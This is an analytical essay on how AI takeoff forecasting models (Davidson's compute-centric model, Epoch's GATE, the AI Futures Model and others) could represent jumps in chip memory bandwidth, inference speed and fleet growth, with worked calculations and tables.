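Many current models of AI takeoff build on one that researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More effective compute lets developers train AI that does a larger share of the economy's cognitive tasks, including research on chips, and better chips make compute cheaper. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three equations of the same form, for ordinary production, hardware research and software research. Davidson also allows for a delay of about a year before hardware improvements come into use.

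In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. The model's median time between those two levels is 3.6 years. A 2.4-fold jump in training compute would close about a tenth of that compute gap on a log scale, equivalent to about four months at the average pace. Faster memory alone would close hardly any of it, because training is mostly compute-bound.

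The model's dates, including its 2045 median for full automation, are now largely outdated. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that newer data on compute and algorithms bring that median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI affects the economy, has a more explicit hardware term. H is the number of operations per year that one dollar of hardware can do, and it improves with research spending R:

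yearly growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

Here θ is the productivity of research, λ measures how much extra spending helps, and a positive φ means that each further gain is harder than the last. Another factor slows the growth as H approaches a physical limit. New chips add to the stock of compute Q, while old ones fail or become obsolete:

yearly change in Q = investment × H − δ × Q

with δ around 30%. Better hardware therefore improves only new purchases, while better software improves every chip already installed.

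Suppose H rises 2.4-fold overnight in a world whose stock of compute has been growing 4.1-fold a year. If investment stays on its old path, the stock a year later is 2.1 times what it would have been. This growth is much too fast, because buyers in this equation can get the new chip in any quantity from the first day. *GATE* includes a penalty for rapid expansion, but the penalty depends on how much computing power buyers add, not on how many chips they need. A better package that needs no new factories therefore incurs the same penalty as a rush to build more chips.

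In *GATE*, the amount of AI labour is the compute assigned to running AI divided by the compute each "digital worker" needs. Any unit of compute can go to either training or running. A chip that speeds up only decode doesn't fit this scheme, because raising the hardware term H would speed up training too, and lowering the compute per worker would also speed up old chips without the new memory. *GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the difference between serial and parallel limits.

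The AI Futures Model takes the growth of compute as given and divides compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and AI coders. A modeller could enter a hardware jump by raising the compute figures from some year onwards, but this would increase compute for all three uses by the same proportion. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added to the model the time a developer needs to train an AI system with improved algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still doesn't account for AI speeding up hardware research. Its developers admit in the same update that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

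METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a simpler version with 8 parameters instead of 33. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research if compute keeps growing at its current rate. Such a model would represent a hardware jump as a temporary rise in that rate.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips and AI that helps to produce more chips. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought puts the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% from software alone, 65% from chip technology alone and 80% from chip production alone. A forecaster can assign HBM4 to chip technology and a new packaging plant to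 chip production. But these categories don't distinguish a chip that trains models faster from one that runs them faster.

### Copies and speed

Dean's estimate of how many AI research assistants a company could run, and how fast, does make that distinction. The example uses 1,000 inference chips projected for 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes (TB) of HBM, 720 TB/s of bandwidth and the arithmetic throughput of 100 H100s. The AI model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 TB at 4 bits each.

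To run as many copies as possible, each chip holds the whole model. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for key-value caches. At 25 GB of cache per copy, each chip has room for 440 copies, so the 1,000 chips can run 440,000. Every step reads the weights and all the caches, 16 TB in total:

720 TB/s ÷ 16 TB = 45 tokens per second for each copy

If the company runs copies as fast as possible, each group of ten chips shares one set of weights and serves only ten copies. The group reads about 5.3 TB per step at a combined 7,200 TB/s, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens per second. The company can then run only 1,000 copies, each 30 times as fast as before, and their total output is about a fifteenth of what the 440,000 copies produced.

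All the choices in between follow from one formula:

speed per copy = chips per group × bandwidth per chip ÷ (weights + copies per group × cache per copy)

The formula leaves out arithmetic, which also limits speed. Each token takes two operations per weight, or 20 trillion in total. Even if a chip could do 4-bit arithmetic at four times its 16-bit rate and never stood idle, it could produce only about 20,000 tokens per second. Running the 440 copies at Dean's 45 tokens per second each would require 19,800. With 8-bit arithmetic, each copy would run at about half Dean's rate.

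Suppose a new kind of memory multiplies bandwidth by 2.4 and changes nothing else. These are the resulting speeds, in tokens per second per copy.

| Copies | Chips per group | Original memory | 2.4× bandwidth, ignoring arithmetic | 2.4× bandwidth, with the arithmetic limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 440,000 | 1 | 45 | 108 | 45 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 400 | 990 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 960 | 2,300 | 2,000 |
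| 1,000 | 10 | 1,350 | 3,240 | 3,240 |

The chips' peak arithmetic rate is the same, so training compute hasn't changed. The faster memory raises the top speed at which copies of a model can run, but barely changes their speed when there are many of them. A takeoff model that measures compute by arithmetic rate would show no change, while one that measures it by memory bandwidth would show 2.4 times as much compute for everything, including training.

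The high-speed end would probably move less than the table suggests. At 3,240 tokens per second, the chips have 309 microseconds to produce each token. Nvidia's LPX system, which seems to be limited mostly by delays, needs nearly that long per token for Gemma, a model about 300 times smaller.

More memory capacity moves the curve in the other direction. With twice the memory at the original speed, each chip would have room for 1,152 copies, but the arithmetic limit would hold each copy to about 17 tokens per second.

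Dean's projected chip is more like a rack than a chip, and such racks now exist. A Rubin rack has 1,382 TB/s of bandwidth and 20.7 TB of HBM. By the same method, 1,000 racks could run 557,000 copies at 73 tokens per second each, ignoring communication losses.

### Three hardware terms instead of one

A takeoff model could represent these changes by tracking effective training capacity and effective inference capacity separately, each summed over all running chips. It also needs a third term for the highest speed per user that a company can get at a price worth paying.

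Comparing past chip generations is a simple way to test whether the extra terms are worth including. If arithmetic speed were a good proxy for the other hardware measures, the columns of this table would roughly agree.

| Step | Gain in peak arithmetic at equal precision | Gain in inference per GPU, easier case | Gain in inference per GPU, harder case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 to H200 | 1.0 | 1.1 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 5 (DeepSeek R1 at 100 tokens per second) |
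| H100 to GB200 | 2.5 | 11 (DeepSeek R1 at 54) | 32 (DeepSeek R1 at 100) |
| GB200 to Rubin | 3.5 | 2.9 (DeepSeek R1 at up to 100) | nearly 6 (DeepSeek R1 at 200) |

The hardware step with the biggest gain in arithmetic isn't the one with the biggest gain in inference, so no fixed factor would convert gains in arithmetic into gains in inference.

To combine the three terms, a modeller needs to know how companies divide their chips among different uses. Dean guessed that in 2025 a leading company would use 45% of its compute for training runs and experiments, and the other 55% for work that mostly generates text, such as producing training data, assisting researchers and serving customers.

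The line between training and inference is also blurring. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, which the chips must first generate. Dean expected post-training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, to take at least 90% of training compute in 2027. If so, faster memory would speed up part of training too, and the training term needs an Amdahl's law correction for the share of time spent on decode.

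*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* goes further and proposes a separate scaling model for each type of chip architecture. This would show developments that are hard to see in an average, such as a small number of very fast SRAM machines. But there are too few measured results to fit many separate curves, so three terms seem like a reasonable compromise.

The next question is how each chip's performance x should change over time. A modeller can start with the random walk with drift and add an occasional jump:

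log x(next year) = log x(this year) + μ + n + J

The jump term J equals log j with probability p and is zero otherwise. The average growth rate in past data already includes jumps, so the modeller has to subtract p × log j from it to get μ, the growth rate without jumps. Otherwise the forecast counts the jumps twice.

This version predicts Rubin's bandwidth only slightly better. A forecaster in 2022 who used the trend from the V100 to the H100 and expected one 2.4-fold jump per decade (p = 0.1 and j = 2.4) would have given a 66% chance to no jump by 2026, with bandwidth near 6.8 TB/s, and a 29% chance to one jump, with bandwidth near 16 TB/s. Rubin has 19.2 TB/s. Adding jumps raises the probability of a chip with at least that much bandwidth from about 12% to 18%. This improvement partly reflects hindsight, because 2.4 was chosen to match the increase that came with Blackwell and Rubin.

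Supply limits and deployment delays affect the installed fleet more than the jump term does. The model should limit chip sales to what the scarcest input or the buyers' budget allows, and count chips as running only from one or two quarters after their sale until they retire. The limit on sales prevents the error in *GATE* and lets a modeller represent an HBM shortage without changing the chips' specifications.

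### What a jump is worth in months

A gain in the fleet's capacity converts to time as follows:

months = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The table applies this to a chip with 2.4 times the bandwidth of its predecessor, in a fleet whose total bandwidth grows by a factor of 4.1 each year.

| Case | Gain in the fleet's bandwidth | Equivalent growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every chip improves at once | 2.4× | 7 months |
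| Every chip improves at once, but HBM stacks are scarce, as in the H100-to-B200 example | 1.5× | 3 months |
| First year of sales in the earlier fleet example | 1.21× | 7 weeks |
| First year of sales with a fixed budget, at Rubin's relative cost | 1.035× | 9 days |

The growth rate is a minor source of error here. Across Epoch AI's range of 4.0- to 4.5-fold growth a year, the top row varies only from 7.0 to 7.6 months. The assumptions about supply and price matter far more. In the same fleet example, the gain reaches 2.1-fold in the third year, equivalent to about six months of growth.

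A single company can adopt new chips much faster than the world average. A developer that fills a large new data centre with the first year's output could get most of the seven-month gain almost immediately. Many takeoff models follow a leading company, so a modeller should use that company's mix of chips where possible.

These figures are months of growth in memory bandwidth, not months of AI progress. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. Extra inference capacity can increase the impact right away, because companies can run more copies of trained models. It improves capabilities only indirectly, for example through more AI research assistants or more reinforcement learning.

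### Faster chip design and serial speed

Hardware jumps would matter more if AI made them more frequent. Nvidia's last two generations each multiplied memory bandwidth by 2.4 over about two years. If AI-assisted design halved that interval, bandwidth per chip would rise 13.8-fold in three years instead of 3.7-fold. If the whole fleet improved at the same pace, the difference would equal about 11 months of growth at the present rate.

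The AI Futures Project accounts for this possibility by judgement, outside its model. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. According to the project, Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because AI might speed up hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. For the same reason, in August 2026 Brendan Halstead capped takeoff length at a random value in each simulation, sometimes as short as two years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that including hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. These adjustments may well be sensible, but they don't separate the effect of better chips from that of more factories.

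Jumps in speed per user could also matter more than fleet totals indicate. By default, the AI Futures Model raises the amount of parallel coding labour to the power 0.5, because each extra worker adds less. With 2.4 times as many AI coders, a company gets only about 1.55 times as much useful coding. If each coder worked 2.4 times as fast instead, the gain could be close to 2.4 times. Total tokens per second would be the same in both cases, so a model that tracks only total inference can't represent the difference.

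Generating tokens faster speeds up research less when each step also requires a slow experiment. Suppose a research task needs a million tokens in sequence. This takes 6.2 hours at 45 tokens per second and 12 minutes at 1,350. If the researcher then has to wait six hours for an experiment, the whole cycle shrinks from about 12 hours to a little over 6, so a 30-fold gain in token speed makes the research only about twice as fast. The speedup is much larger for work such as mathematics or short programming tasks, where AI can check each result quickly.

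### Algorithms and slow factories

Recent progress in algorithms is the best argument that hardware jumps matter less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a fortieth of the operations Dean expected a leading company to use in a training run by February 2026.

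Even a jump that improves training saves less time when algorithms improve quickly. Dean expected a leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. Studies cited in *GATE* found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 5.7-fold to 8.6-fold a year, so a 2.4-fold jump in training compute equals five to six months of growth. The jump would save less time if algorithms now improve faster than they did in those older studies.

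But better algorithms also depend on hardware. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. The AI Futures Model represents this dependence by setting aside a share of compute for experiments. In most of its simulations, software still contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI.

In 38% of the simulations, AI's improving judgement about which experiments to run is then enough to accelerate progress without more compute. In the median case, each doubling of research speed from better judgement alone takes 20% longer than the last. Compute growth matters much more when doublings slow in this way, and some simulated takeoffs stall until more compute arrives. A modeller who tests hardware jumps should therefore report the slowing simulations separately, because averaging them with the accelerating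 ones would hide most of the jumps' effect.

The time needed to build chip factories is another reason to expect less from hardware during a fast takeoff. *GATE* assumes that a factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the best guess is that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year between starting a project and using the result. Simply extrapolating OpenAI's growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. If takeoff lasts one year, a factory begun at the start can't contribute, but changes that use existing factories still can, such as making shorter HBM stacks or assigning more chips to fast inference.

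The timing of takeoff also determines which transitions can matter. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Their most aggressive earlier forecast had given this a less than 4% chance. A year at that pace adds more than eight months of extra progress, slightly more than the largest hardware jump in the table above.

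They now expect AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. On that schedule, most of the hardware that matters, including Rubin and LPX, is already on sale. Stacked flash, which analysts expect in mass production in 2028, would come too late to affect the first stage of takeoff. If METR's earlier median of late 2032 is more accurate, two or three more generations of memory will arrive before such AI does.
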